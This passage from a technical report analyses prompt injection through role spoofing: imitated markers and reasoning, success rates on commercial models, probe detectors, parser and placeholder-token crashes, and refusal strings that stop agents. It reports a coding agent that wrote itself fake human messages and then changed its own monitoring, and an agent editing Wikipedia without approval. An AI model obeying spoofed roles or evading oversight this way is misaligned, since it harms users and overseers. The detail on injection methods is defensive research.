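The result of swapping one special token for another is harder to explain this way. The replacement was an end-of-text token on Qwen3-8B and a token that marks calls to built-in tools on Llama-3.1. Neither normally opens a message, but the attack stayed at or near full strength with both. Perhaps the models learned to respond to a property that the vectors of special tokens share, and that the nearest ordinary token on Llama-3.1 also has. It is not known what that property might be.

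## Why imitations written in ordinary text also work

If a tokenizer encodes all outside text as ordinary tokens, only the operator can insert the real markers. The model still has to work out who wrote each message, and it can get this wrong even though the sequence contains all the information it needs. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) use the term "role confusion" for the mistake of treating text as coming from a different speaker than the one its markers indicate. Role spoofing is the attack that deliberately causes this mistake.

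The mistake also happens without an attacker. Dwyer (2026) reported in *Claude mixes up who said what* that Claude sometimes sent itself messages and then attributed them to the user. In a LessWrong post, Young described something similar in the coding agent Claude Code while it monitored training runs on its own. It wrote itself messages labelled as human and made a change to the monitoring that one of them called for. Both reports are users' anecdotes, so they don't show how common the mistake is.

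### The correct rule and two shortcuts

The correct rule is to find the last real special token that opened a message and read the role that follows it. An outsider cannot produce this token. Edelman and colleagues proved that a transformer, the standard design for language models, needs only two layers to follow this rule.

The same two-layer model can also follow two shortcuts if a few of its settings change. In the first, it infers a message's role from the style and subject of the text. Short requests usually come from users, for instance, and blocks of JSON from tools. In the second, it uses the role given after the start of a message, as in the correct rule, but accepts anything that resembles a start marker.

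In simplified form, the model computes a score

z = (1 − w)C + wR,

and takes the speaker for the user if z is positive and for a tool if z is negative. C measures how much the wording resembles a user's. It averages log(p/q) over nearby tokens, where p is how often users write a token and q is how often tools return it. R is +1 if the role word after the latest start marker is "user" and −1 if it is "tool". The weight w sets how much the markers count. Suppose an email in a tool result sounds like a user, with C = 2 and R = −1. With w = 1 the score is −1, which is correct, but with w = 0.5 it is 0.5, and the model takes the email for the user's words.

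Another setting, η, determines how much an imitation marker counts as a start when the model looks for R. The correct rule has w = 1 and η = 0. The table shows how each rule performs when a tool result imitates a user.

| Rule | No imitation | Imitated content | Imitated markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Correct | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Read the role after any apparent start marker | Correct | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
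| Read the role after a real special token | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

η acts only on imitation markers, so in a conversation without them, every value of η produces exactly the same output. Training on such conversations therefore doesn't favor the safe value. The proof shows that ordinary training data cannot determine which rule a model learns, but it doesn't show which rule a real model will learn.

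### What models pick up instead

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, suspected that models trained to resist prompt injection had learned what attacks look like but not how to tell speakers apart. Earlier studies could not show whether this was true because they always put the attacks in the user's message, in both training and testing.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 harmless examples. In each, the user's message could be read either as material for the system's task or as an instruction, and the target answer treated it as material. The model's resistance to one set of attempts to extract the system message rose from 10% to 90%. But when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its answers stayed largely the same. It had learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions, whichever message they appeared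 in. Adding swapped examples to the training data made the model rely much less on this shortcut, and resistance to a harder set of extraction attempts rose from 33% to 96%.

Another shortcut then appeared, in which the model treated the text nearest the beginning as the system's. Its success on a simple password task fell from 100% to below 50% when a few general sentences preceded the main instruction in the system message. Changing only the numbers that encode each token's position had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues could reduce this shortcut too with more examples, but they expected others to appear. They suspect that role markers are a weak signal because models see so little text in chat format before instruction tuning. Training the markers' own vectors barely helped, so they tried changing the position numbers instead.

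Position has a different effect in other models. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models given conflicting instructions. In every Qwen model, a policy placed first in the system message lost most conflicts with later lines. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, the policy won most of the conflicts in which the model acted.

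Ye and colleagues used role probes to estimate which role a model has assigned to each token. These probes are simple classifiers that take as input the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token. In real conversations, a role's style and its markers appear together, so a probe could learn either. To keep the probes from learning style, the researchers took passages of web text and placed each one between the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the wording stayed the same, a probe could distinguish the roles only by their markers.

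They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening. The model's earlier reasoning scored 85% as reasoning when it had its proper markers, 83% when it had no markers, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in user markers. In four open-weight models, text in a user's style scored between 76% and 88% as user text even inside a tool result.

To test whether style could also give text authority, they wrote arguments for answering a harmful request in the style of a model's reasoning and put them in the user's message. The six OpenAI models they tested had refused nearly all such requests. With the imitated reasoning added, the requests succeeded between 17% and 52% of the time on the GPT-5 models and more than 80% of the time on the others. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones. Rewording the arguments in a different style cut the average success rate from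 61% to 10%, so the style mattered far more than the reasoning.

The probes also predicted how often ordinary agent attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the success rate rose from 2% for instructions the probe scored as least like a user's to 70% for those it scored as most like a user's.

In the same-text experiment, encoding the markers as ordinary tokens cut the attack's success on Llama-3.1 by 58 percentage points, even though the style and wording stayed the same. Ye and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that, to a model, sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one. Even without misreading the speaker, a model may detect a conflict between speakers and still follow the lower-ranking one. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that when the system message and the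 user conflicted, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message only 10% of the time, although its activations contained a readable signal of how it was resolving the conflict.

### Imitations against commercial models

Edelman and colleagues combined imitated content with imitated markers and tested the combination on six commercial models, using tasks from AgentDojo's "workspace" family. Some of these tasks are so plainly malicious that a model might refuse them from anyone, so a low attack success rate alone would not show that the model had recognised the request as coming from an outsider. To control for this, they also had the user request the same tasks directly. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model carried out.

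| Model | User asked | Tool result asked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6 | 29.7 | 103.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9 | 45.2 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8 | 47.8 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 61.7 | 92.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5 | 43.2 | 65.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 22.0 | 63.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro carried out 66.6% of the tasks when the request came from the user and 61.7% when it came from the imitation, a ratio of 92.6%. If it had reliably identified the tool result as an outsider's text, the ratio would have been near zero. Opus 5's ratio is above 100%, but the excess is within the margin of error, and Edelman and colleagues doubt that the model is really more likely to follow injected requests than the user's own.

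These results depend on the permissive assumption that the attacker's text enters the tool result unescaped, although the researchers did split special tokens into ordinary ones. AgentDojo normally converts tool results to YAML, which escapes quotation marks and line breaks. With YAML restored, GPT-5.4's ratio was still 86.6%, but the attack did not work on Opus 5. With JSON and the same characters escaped, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Escaping therefore helps, but how much depends on the format and the model.

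A second testbed almost entirely removed malicious tasks as a factor. Claude Opus 5 wrote 24 tasks about bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control, and Edelman and colleagues drew both the user's task and the attacker's from this pool. Each task required the model to read one tool result and then make one specific call, so following the imitation and ignoring it led to different, checkable actions. The attack succeeded every time on GPT-5.4, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and more than 98% of the time on Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It succeeded only 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, though that model had shown no such resistance on AgentDojo.

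To find out which shortcut each model used, the researchers ran an attribution test. They quoted a few words from a conversation, asked the model whether the message containing them was a tool result, and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". In one version, they pasted several genuine messages into a single message without imitation markers, so only the content suggested the wrong speaker. In the other, they filled the messages with random web text and added imitation markers, so only the apparent structure was misleading.

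Most models made mistakes in both versions, but in different proportions. Imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content almost never did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. This is further evidence against the idea that models identify the speaker by style alone. The exact proportions are less reliable because the results changed with the wording of the question.

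### Training against one kind of imitation

Developers have trained their models on many prompt injections, most of which don't imitate markers. Edelman and colleagues built a toy version of this training to see what it might teach. They trained a two-layer model to respond differently to users and tools, whose tokens came from different distributions. The model first learned from text that mostly had no markers, with some plain-text markers mixed in, and then from clean conversations with special tokens. In the last phase, half the conversations contained messages with the wrong speaker's content, and the model was trained to respond according to the true role.

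Before the last training phase, attacks using imitated content worked on the model and attacks using imitation markers did not. After that phase, the reverse was true. Attacks that combined the two worked both before and after. The model's attention had shifted from nearby content to the latest role word that appeared to start a message, whether or not a message really started there. The training examples contained no imitation markers, so training raised w without lowering η.

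The same thing happened in a full-sized model. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B on the attribution test, one against misleading content and the other against imitation markers, then tested both on imitations held out of training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Trained against content | Trained against markers |
|---|---|---|---|
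| No imitation | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Misleading content | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Imitations of other markers | 0 | 36.2 | 100 |

Each copy learned to resist the kind of imitation it was trained against perfectly, but learned almost nothing about resisting the other kind. A developer could train on both kinds, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may resist all the imitations they tested. But they expect such training to be brittle, since it doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the correct rule. The copy trained against markers did generalise to every held-out marker style, which partly counts against that expectation.

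### What developers report about newer models

Developers report much lower attack success rates in their own tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, gives attacks on its main prompt injection benchmark a 0.2% chance of success in one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. In coding tasks, an automated attacker succeeded in 0.56% of attempts. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates between 2.94% and 3.77% for instructions hidden in content that agents read.

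These averages can't be compared directly with a ratio of 103.6%, because none of them separates imitations of the user from other attacks or shows how often the model would have done the same thing for the user. The low rates are still some evidence that the model resists role spoofing, since Anthropic's automated attacker had 200 attempts at each coding scenario and might have found that technique. However, the attacker had practised on earlier models, and the tools may have escaped characters in its text. Opus 5's resistance under YAML suggests that such formatting details matter.

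The closest published test used imitated reasoning. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack its other models, found an attack called Fake Chain-of-Thought. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train its production models and credits it with making Sol its most robust model to prompt injection so far. Training can evidently suppress an imitation once the developer knows about it. It would take something like the attribution test to find out whether Sol now tracks speakers correctly or is only less likely to trust text that looks like reasoning.

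### Why some open models seemed to resist

These results seem to conflict with the same-text experiment, where attacks on three of four open-weight families succeeded much less often once the imitation markers were ordinary tokens. The conflict is partly due to how the studies measured success. Ordinary-token attacks on those three families still succeeded in 11% to 49% of cases, while the raw rates for the six commercial models on AgentDojo ran from 22% to 62%. Opus 5's 29.7% was lower than Llama-3.1's 39.7% for direct harm. The commercial models look so much worse mainly because Edelman and colleagues divided the raw rates by how often the model would comply with the user, which Zhan and colleagues did not measure. The benchmarks also differ, so the raw rates are only roughly comparable.

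The imitations differed as well. Zhan and colleagues used one fixed text per family, which imitated the opening of a system message. Edelman and colleagues imitated both the content and the markers of a user message, and say that the attack works on modern models "when implemented correctly". Yang and colleagues' results give this some support. Their forged user messages, written in ordinary tokens, usually worked on a set of models that included Llama-3.1-8B when the prompt had no defence.

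There may also be a real difference between models. When Zhan and colleagues capitalised the first letter of each ordinary-token marker, the attack's success rate fell by 39 points on Qwen3-8B but by less than 5 on Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS, so a marker's exact spelling seems to have little effect on those three. Qwen3-8B, the model that did not resist, inferred the apparent boundary from the text in its reasoning. More capable commercial models may be better at this inference and so more vulnerable in this respect. But GLM-4.5 also reasons and still resisted, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

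Hosted services also hide their token IDs. Edelman and colleagues assume that commercial providers split typed markers into ordinary tokens. If a provider did not, the result for its model would partly reflect real special tokens. Testing both groups' imitations on the same open-weight models would remove most of these doubts.

### Comparing the true role with the one the model assigns

The serving software always has a record of which messages are tool results, even when the model misidentifies them. Edelman and colleagues built a detector that uses this record. It raises an alarm when the model treats part of a tool result as coming from another source.

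The first detection method tested was asking the model who had sent each passage. On Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, this caught every injection in the test and raised no false alarms. But it required much more computation, and an attacker who knew about the question could write injections that influenced the answer. Against those injections, detection fell to 0% on Gemma and 25% on Qwen.

They then used role probes, which read the model's activations without asking it anything. Ye and colleagues had left open whether their probes could serve as detectors. Edelman and colleagues trained theirs on whole conversations instead of single messages, and filled those conversations with random tokens so that nothing in the wording hinted at the speaker. For each token t in a tool result, the probe estimates the probability p(t) that the model is treating it as something other than tool output. The alarm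 goes off if

max p(t) > τ,

where the maximum is over all the tokens in the message and τ is a threshold. Taking the maximum means that a short imitation counts in full even inside a long, harmless document.

On both models, the probes caught more than 99% of the attacks at a threshold that produced no false alarms, and they also caught every injection adapted to defeat the direct question. They did better than probes trained on actual injections and the best of more than a hundred probes modeled on Ye and colleagues' method. The comparison counted only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs. That is reasonable for a detector of role confusion, but it leaves out failed attacks that an operator might also want to know about.

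The probe raised no false alarms in 2,156 clean runs and conversations. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 700, which would be a nuisance for an agent that reads thousands of tool results a day. The clean material was ordinary agent work, so it's also unclear how often an innocent chat log or a tutorial on chat templates would set off a false alarm. Edelman and colleagues report no attacks optimised against the probe itself. Only whoever runs the model can use the probe, because it needs the model's activations.

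Anthropic already runs probes on tool results, and in its coding tests they reduced the attacker's success rate on Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts. Those probes are designed to detect prompt injection in general, whereas a role probe can detect only role spoofing. Suppose an email contains an undisguised request to forward a bank statement, and the model complies while correctly treating the email as tool output. A role probe would not flag this attack, because the role the model assigns to the email matches its actual role.

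## End markers and placeholder tokens in serving software

The programs around a model also act on tokens. They compare the model's output with a list of markers and respond to any match, for example by ending the reply or running a tool. They look for exact matches, so the style of a stranger's text doesn't affect the result. But a match only shows that the marker is present. The model might have been using it as a control signal, explaining it to a user or copying it from a stranger's email.

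### How a reply ends

A reply usually ends when the model generates an end-of-turn token, like the one at position 21 in the email example. Developers can also set stop strings, pieces of text that end the reply when the model writes them, and a length limit in case no end marker appears. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists other reasons a reply can end, such as a tool call, a full context window or a refusal. Anthropic returns the reason with every successful response, so an application can tell a complete answer from a truncated one.

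Software recognises end tokens by their IDs and stop strings by their characters, as nm-vllm's *Source code for vllm.sampling_params* shows for one version of vLLM. If the model spells out an end token's name in ordinary tokens, the reply continues. A stop string ends the reply whichever tokens spell it, so encoding outside text as ordinary tokens does not prevent this.

Both checks cover only what the model generates. A forged end marker in an email may mislead the model about where the email ends, but it can stop the reply only if the model repeats it, for example when the user asks for an exact copy.

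Innocent text can end a reply in the same way. Suppose a developer picks three hash signs as a stop string because the prompt uses them to separate examples. A user then asks for a report with subheadings, which in the common Markdown format can begin with three hash signs. The reply ends at the first one. By default vLLM also removes the stop string, so the user sees a report that breaks off for no visible reason. (Mail servers had to deal with a similar problem, because a line containing only a full stop ends an email.)

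If the model produces no end marker that the software recognises, generation continues to the length limit. This probably explains why Carlini saw a GPT-4 reply run on into unrelated text. Attackers can exploit this because long replies use more compute, with every token requiring another pass through the model. *ThinkTrap*, a paper from the NDSS security symposium, describes prompts that kept several commercial models generating at great length or without end. Recent versions of vLLM can be set to detect repetitive output, according to vLLM's *sampling_params*, but a length limit stops generation whatever the model writes.

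A genuine end marker can also come too early. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* warns that Claude sometimes answers a tool result with two or three tokens and no content, then ends its turn. One cause is an application that always adds user text straight after tool results. Claude picks up the pattern and ends its turn to leave room for the user. The software correctly stops at the marker and reports the same stop reason as for a finished answer, so the application also has to check for empty replies.

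### Finding tool calls in the output

Serving software also has to find tool calls in the model's output. vLLM and NVIDIA's *Tool Call Parsing Dynamo* both use parsers that look for the format a particular model family uses. When vLLM leaves the choice of tools to the model, it normally lets the model write freely and then extracts any calls from the raw text.

vLLM's tool-calling documentation includes an outline for developers who want to write their own parser. For a finished reply, the parser receives only a string, so it can't tell whether a marker was a special token. For a reply that arrives piece by piece, the parser also receives the token IDs and could check them.

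Some parsers accept a wide range of formats. The one for Salesforce's xLAM models accepts calls between tags, bare JSON lists, and JSON inside a code block. Assistants also use code blocks to show examples, so a model explaining how to call a tool could accidentally call it. A forged call in an email has no direct effect, because the parser reads only the model's output. But if the model repeats the email in its reply, the parser has no record that a stranger wrote that part.

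Missing markers cause the opposite failure. Llama 3.2 models produce no tokens marking where a call starts or ends, so vLLM's parser for them requires a reply to contain either only text or only calls. According to the documentation, Llama's smaller models often get the format wrong. When the outlined parser finds no call, it returns the whole output as text. In the email example, the user would see the call as text, and the mail program would never run.

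vLLM can prevent malformed arguments by restricting which tokens the model may choose while it writes a call. It does this whenever the application demands a call, and otherwise only if the developer marks at least one tool as strict. This makes the call readable to software, but it doesn't establish that the user wanted it. An application can also turn tool calls off for a single request, in which case vLLM returns only text.

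### Placeholder tokens for images and video

Some models take images and video as well as text. The serving software converts each image into a series of vectors, and placeholder tokens mark where those vectors belong in the sequence. A placeholder implies that there is an image to go with it, so the software has to check each placeholder against the data it received.

Placeholders and images can be mismatched when a request includes an image but its prompt has no placeholder for it. This happened to a developer in *Qwen 2.5 Image inference error*, a thread on vLLM's forum. vLLM rejected the request with an error message stating that it had expected one place for an image and found none. The developer had to fix the prompt, but the message identified the problem.

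For a long time, vLLM crashed in the reverse case, when a request contained the typed names but no image or video. This is the placeholder flaw mentioned earlier, CVE-2026-44222. According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409* (2026), vLLM read the typed names as control tokens, counted the placeholders, and looked up the dimensions of the matching images or videos to work out each token's position. The list of dimensions was empty, but the code read from it without checking its length. The lookup failed, and no other part of the program handled the error.

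The person who sent the request got a server error. In some deployments, that single request also shut down the worker (the process that runs the model), and capacity stayed reduced until someone restarted it by hand. A student asking what a placeholder token is for could have accidentally caused the same crash as an attacker.

Version 0.20.0 fixed the flaw, which affected models that use the faulty position calculation. The researchers reproduced it on version 0.10.0 with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) classifies it as improper validation of an array index. That category describes the failed lookup but not the earlier step in which typed text became a control token. Checking the length of the list would prevent this crash even if typed names still became placeholders.

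The advisory rates the severity "High", but its score of 6.5 out of 10 is medium. That score is for an attacker who needs some basic access, such as an account, while the advisory's text describes requests from people who have not logged in. secualive.jp's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) lists a score of 7.5, which is high, for an attacker who needs no access. The access requirement accounts for the whole difference, because the scoring formula adds an impact of 3.60 to an exploitability of 2.84 with access or 3.89 without it, then rounds up to one decimal place. The higher score seems right for a server open to anyone, and the lower one for a server behind a login. Red Hat's *Bug 2476840 (CVE-2026-44222)* (2026) also rates the flaw high.

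Both scores are based on an attacker who can interrupt the service but can't read or change data. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) listed exploitation as "none" on 13 May 2026, the day after its publication.

### The same fault in other serving software

The advisory credits Pengyu Ding and Ziteng Xu of Ant Group's infrastructure security team, who had presented the vLLM crash and similar ones at Black Hat Europe in 2025. The summary in Black Hat's *Token Injection* (2025) lists six programs for running models: vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, MLX, Ollama and Hugging Face's TGI. It also lists the platforms NVIDIA NIM, Google Vertex AI, Azure AI Foundry, Hugging Face, Meta AI and OpenRouter.

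The slides for *Token Injection*, by Ding, Xu and colleagues, show that a text-only request to TensorRT-LLM corrupted its internal state, and the next request crashed the process on the graphics processor. Ollama, which many people use to run models on their own computers, read memory outside the permitted range and crashed. Some of the systems they tested went down entirely, while others failed only for the person who sent the request.

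That difference also affected how vendors responded. The researchers reported the faults in July and August 2025, and the slides list the ones in vLLM and in services from Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft as fixed. They list no response for SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, TGI or Ollama. MLX's developers did not consider the fault a vulnerability, and Meta treated it as users denying service to themselves. Meta's view is reasonable when people can crash only their own session with text they typed, but it is less convincing for an agent, which may read the text on a web page that a stranger wrote.

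According to the slides, vLLM's developers had fixed the fault by the time of the talk, but the advisory of May 2026 lists every release from 0.6.1 to 0.19.1 as affected. The advisory is the better guide for operators because it names the version that contains the fix.

A crash on a shared server affects everyone using it, but a leak between users would be worse. Ding and colleagues looked for such leaks by sending automatically generated inputs to services whose code they couldn't see. They found no way to read or alter other people's conversations, but they say the search was limited and the question needs deeper research. The talk's summary also lists interrupted chats and polluted context, but the evidence is strongest for crashes.

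### Tasks that end when a phrase appears

An agent's task can continue after the model finishes a reply, because the software keeps calling the model until some condition ends the loop. In several agent frameworks, that condition can be a phrase in a message.

Microsoft's *Termination* describes an option in AutoGen, a framework for building teams of agents, that stops a run when a chosen piece of text appears in a message. A message from any agent counts unless the developer names particular agents, according to Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.conditions*. AutoGen no longer receives new features, according to Microsoft's *AutoGen*, but the method still appears in Microsoft's group chat guide for AutoGen's successor, Agent Framework, where sample code ends the chat when the reviewer's latest message contains "approve". Agent Framework's group chats reached version 1.0 in July 2026, according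 to Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026).

AG2's *Ending a chat* has similar sample code for another agent framework, in which an agent ends the chat when it receives a message containing "done!", in capitals or not. The coding agent mini-swe-agent instead checks command output, and treats a task as complete when the output starts with one of two set phrases (Gulati, 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*). EvalScope's *SWE-bench Verified Mini Agentic*, a coding test modelled on that agent, has the model print such a phrase followed by its changes to the code.

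These rules match text without interpreting it, so it is easy to think of messages that would defeat them.

| Sample or program | What ends the task | Would end it too early | Would fail to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's group chat | "approve" in the reviewer's latest message | "I can't approve this yet" | "You have my approval" |
| AG2's chat | "done!" in a received message | "Well done! Now fix the second part" | "The work is finished" |
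| mini-swe-agent | A set phrase at the start of a command's output | Displaying a file that begins with the phrase | Printing another line before the phrase |

The first row is a realistic risk because Microsoft's sample tells the reviewer to give "constructive feedback or approval" without telling it to use the word "approve". A rejection containing that word would end the chat as if the reviewer had accepted the work, and an acceptance without it would keep the agents revising until they reached the sample's ten-round limit.

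Microsoft's code checks who sent the message, using a name recorded separately from the text. A stranger therefore can't pose as the reviewer, though the reviewer might quote a stranger who used the word. AG2 instead asks a person by default before ending the chat, but if the developer has turned human input off, it ends the chat immediately.

mini-swe-agent is more exposed because it reads its end marker from tool output, which can include a stranger's text. The phrase has to come first, so a mention halfway through a file does no harm. But an agent working on its own documentation could open a page that begins with the phrase and stop before making any changes.

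The main difficulty with Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin with more than 196,000 installs, is missed endings. The plugin gives Claude the same prompt repeatedly until Claude outputs a completion phrase chosen by the user or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Under the plugin's instructions, quoted in *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It*, Claude must not output the phrase unless it is true, even if the task is impossible. This protects against false reports of success, but it leaves Claude no permitted way to end an impossible task. The documentation reproduced in *Ralph Wiggum Plugin* notes that the software matches one exact phrase, so users can't set separate phrases for success and for being stuck. It recommends the limit as the "primary safety mechanism".

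Developers can instead have an agent signal completion with a tool call. In AutoGen, a reviewer agent can end the run by calling a function named "approve", so writing the word in an ordinary message no longer ends it. The software still has to find that call in the model's output, which can be difficult, and an attacker might still persuade the reviewer to make it.

Limits on messages, tokens or time don't depend on the text. Strands Agents, another framework, reports separately when a run has reached its limit on turns or tokens, so an application can distinguish this from finished work. AutoGen lets developers combine a limit with a phrase. If either condition can end the run, it stops at the limit even if the phrase never appears. If the operator requires both, the run can continue past the limit indefinitely while the software waits for the phrase.

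AutoGen also accepts a stop signal from outside the run, for example from a button in the user's interface. No message can trigger that signal, because it doesn't travel through the conversation. But in a team of agents, AutoGen checks for the signal only after an agent has responded, so an agent that is already working when someone presses the button can still finish its turn.

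## Safety stops that outsiders' text can trigger

A safety check can also end a reply. Some AI services run the model alongside classifiers, which are programs that estimate whether text breaks the provider's rules. The text they check may include a stranger's email or web page, so a stranger who knows what triggers the check can stop a system they have no authority over.

### Anthropic's test string

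Anthropic can stream Claude's replies, sending each piece as the model writes it. Since Claude 4, classifiers have been able to cut off a streamed reply if they detect a possible violation. The user might then see half a sentence and no explanation, so applications need to handle this case.

In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation gave developers a test string, a fixed sequence of characters that they could use as a prompt to get a refusal. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that this let them test refusals without writing a prompt that broke the rules.

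The string also worked when it was not the prompt itself. Frichette lists other ways it could reach Claude, such as retrieved documents, tool output and shared chats. In January 2026 the security researcher Lizzie Moratti, posting as morattisec, reported that Claude stopped when someone merely linked to the documentation page and asked what it was. The check evidently did not depend on who had written each part of the conversation.

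The string contained no instruction and did not imitate a role marker, so defences against prompt injection and role spoofing would have had little to detect. Encoding outside text as ordinary tokens would probably not have helped either, because Anthropic offered the string for any developer to type.

The string had to reach the conversation intact to work. Aphyr, a blogger who tested it on web pages, found that it worked in some parts of a page but not in others, probably because the software that fetches pages changes or drops some of their text. Claude also often read a stored copy of a page, so a newly added string could take days to work.

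### Why one email could stop a whole conversation

A chat application normally resends the stored conversation with every request. Suppose the email about Friday's lunch had contained the test string. The assistant reads the email, and its reply ends in a refusal. When the user then asks about something else, the application resends the history, including the email, and gets another refusal.

The refusals continue until the application removes the email from the history. Anthropic told developers to remove or change the refused turn, and warned that they would otherwise keep getting refusals. But deleting only the user's latest question would leave the string in the tool output. Clearing the whole history would work only until the assistant opened the same email again.

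### How people used the string

Aphyr added the string to every page of his blog because he was receiving so much spam written by language models. When he asked Claude about one of his pages, the chat paused with a notice about safety filters. Another site owner, cerement, put the string on a page in February (*of agents and refusals*, 2026).

In March 2026, Wikipedia editors used the string against TomWikiAssist, an agent built on Claude that had been writing articles without the approval Wikipedia requires for bots. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent fell silent the first time. When an editor tried the string again about a week later, it had no effect. An editor checked the agent's public code and found that the operator had changed it between the two attempts.

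In *The Refusal String Attack*, a post on the agent's own blog, clawtom (2026) reports that every scheduled run that fetched the agent's Wikipedia talk page stopped without an error message. The logs showed policy violations, which suggested that the agent was misbehaving. The operator first removed the agent's Wikipedia task, but the runs kept stopping because the string was already in the stored context. Finding the cause took twelve hours. The operator then cleared the context and added a filter that replaces the string before the model receives it. An AI agent wrote this account, but the code change that the Wikipedia editor found supports the part about the filter.

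Site owners and Wikipedia's editors had understandable reasons for keeping an agent out, but the string worked equally well for people with worse reasons. Frichette notes that a customer could use it to stop an automated compliance check on their own account, and lists a case of malware that used it. The string could also reveal that a service ran on Claude, which would help someone plan a more specific attack.

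Such a stop is especially harmful in an automated audit. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes a system that reads a document and then decides which checks to run. If the document contains the string, the model stops before it chooses any checks. Unless the software treats the refusal as a failure, the record can look like that of a completed audit.

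Frichette reports that Anthropic had stopped the string from triggering refusals by May 2026. Anthropic's documentation page, *Handle streaming refusals*, no longer includes it. Developers can still test how they handle refusals by having their own code return a made-up one, which no outsider's text can set off.

The patch removed the test trigger, but a classifier can still end a reply, which is the kind of stop the trigger was meant to test. The documentation still tells developers to reset the conversation after such a stop. Refusals now come with a policy category and an explanation, which would have made the Wikipedia agent's problem easier to diagnose.

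### The EICAR test file had the same problem

Antivirus software has long had a similar test, the EICAR file. It is a harmless program of 68 typed characters that most antivirus products react to as if it were a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works.

Under the original definition, antivirus products were supposed to detect any file that began with the 68-character test string. AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016) describes a virus that began with this string, which many products reported as the harmless test file. It also describes products that flagged files containing the string further down, although the definition didn't require this.

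EICAR and the antivirus companies tightened the definition of the test file in 2003. A file now counts only if it starts with the exact string, has only blank characters such as spaces and line breaks after it, and is at most 128 characters long. An email that quotes the string in a sentence therefore doesn't qualify.

Anthropic could have used a similar rule for Claude, making the string work only when it was the sole text in a conversation. Developers could still have tested with it by sending it alone. A stranger's email could not have triggered it, because the conversation would also have contained the user's request. One of Aphyr's readers predicted a less strict rule, under which the string would work in a developer's request but not in the material the model was reading.

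The two tests also differ in how much they stop. An antivirus program typically quarantines the test file and keeps scanning, whereas Claude's refusal stopped the conversation, including work unrelated to the text containing the string.

Antivirus products can also react to harmless data that contains patterns from real viruses. *From Malware Signatures to Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2016) showed how an attacker could exploit this to make a scanner delete a user's emails, remove browser cookies or help hide password guessing. An attacker who lacks permission to delete files can supply data that makes the scanner use its own permission to delete them. Tightening the definition of the EICAR file does not prevent these attacks, because the scanner is reacting to patterns it needs to detect real viruses.

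### Planting text to stop attacking agents

The security company Tracebit used the same weakness against attackers. It sells canaries, which are decoy resources, such as fake passwords, that alert the owner when someone reads them. In *Context Bombs* (July 2026), the company put text on forbidden topics, which it calls a context bomb, inside a canary so that an AI agent that broke in and read it might trigger its own safety checks.

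Tracebit built a cloud account with about 300 resources and enough security mistakes to allow ten different attacks. It gave each agent a login with few privileges and told it to explore the account and do as much as it could without destroying anything. In some runs the account had no decoys, and in others it had one decoy containing the planted text. The agents did not know which version they were in. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached each outcome, from 152 runs in total.

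| Model | Outcome | No decoy | Decoy with planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Full administrator access | 93 | 0 |
| GLM 5.2 | Full administrator access | 64 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any of the ten attacks | 90 | 0 |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any of the ten attacks | 100 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any of the ten attacks | 80 | 22 |
| All five | Full administrator access | 57 | 5 |
| All five | Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36 | 1 |
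| All five | Any of the ten attacks | 91 | 15 |

The effect is large, but the success rates of zero are uncertain because they come from few runs. If Tracebit divided the runs evenly, each model had about 15 runs in each version of the account. No successes in 15 runs is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 20%.

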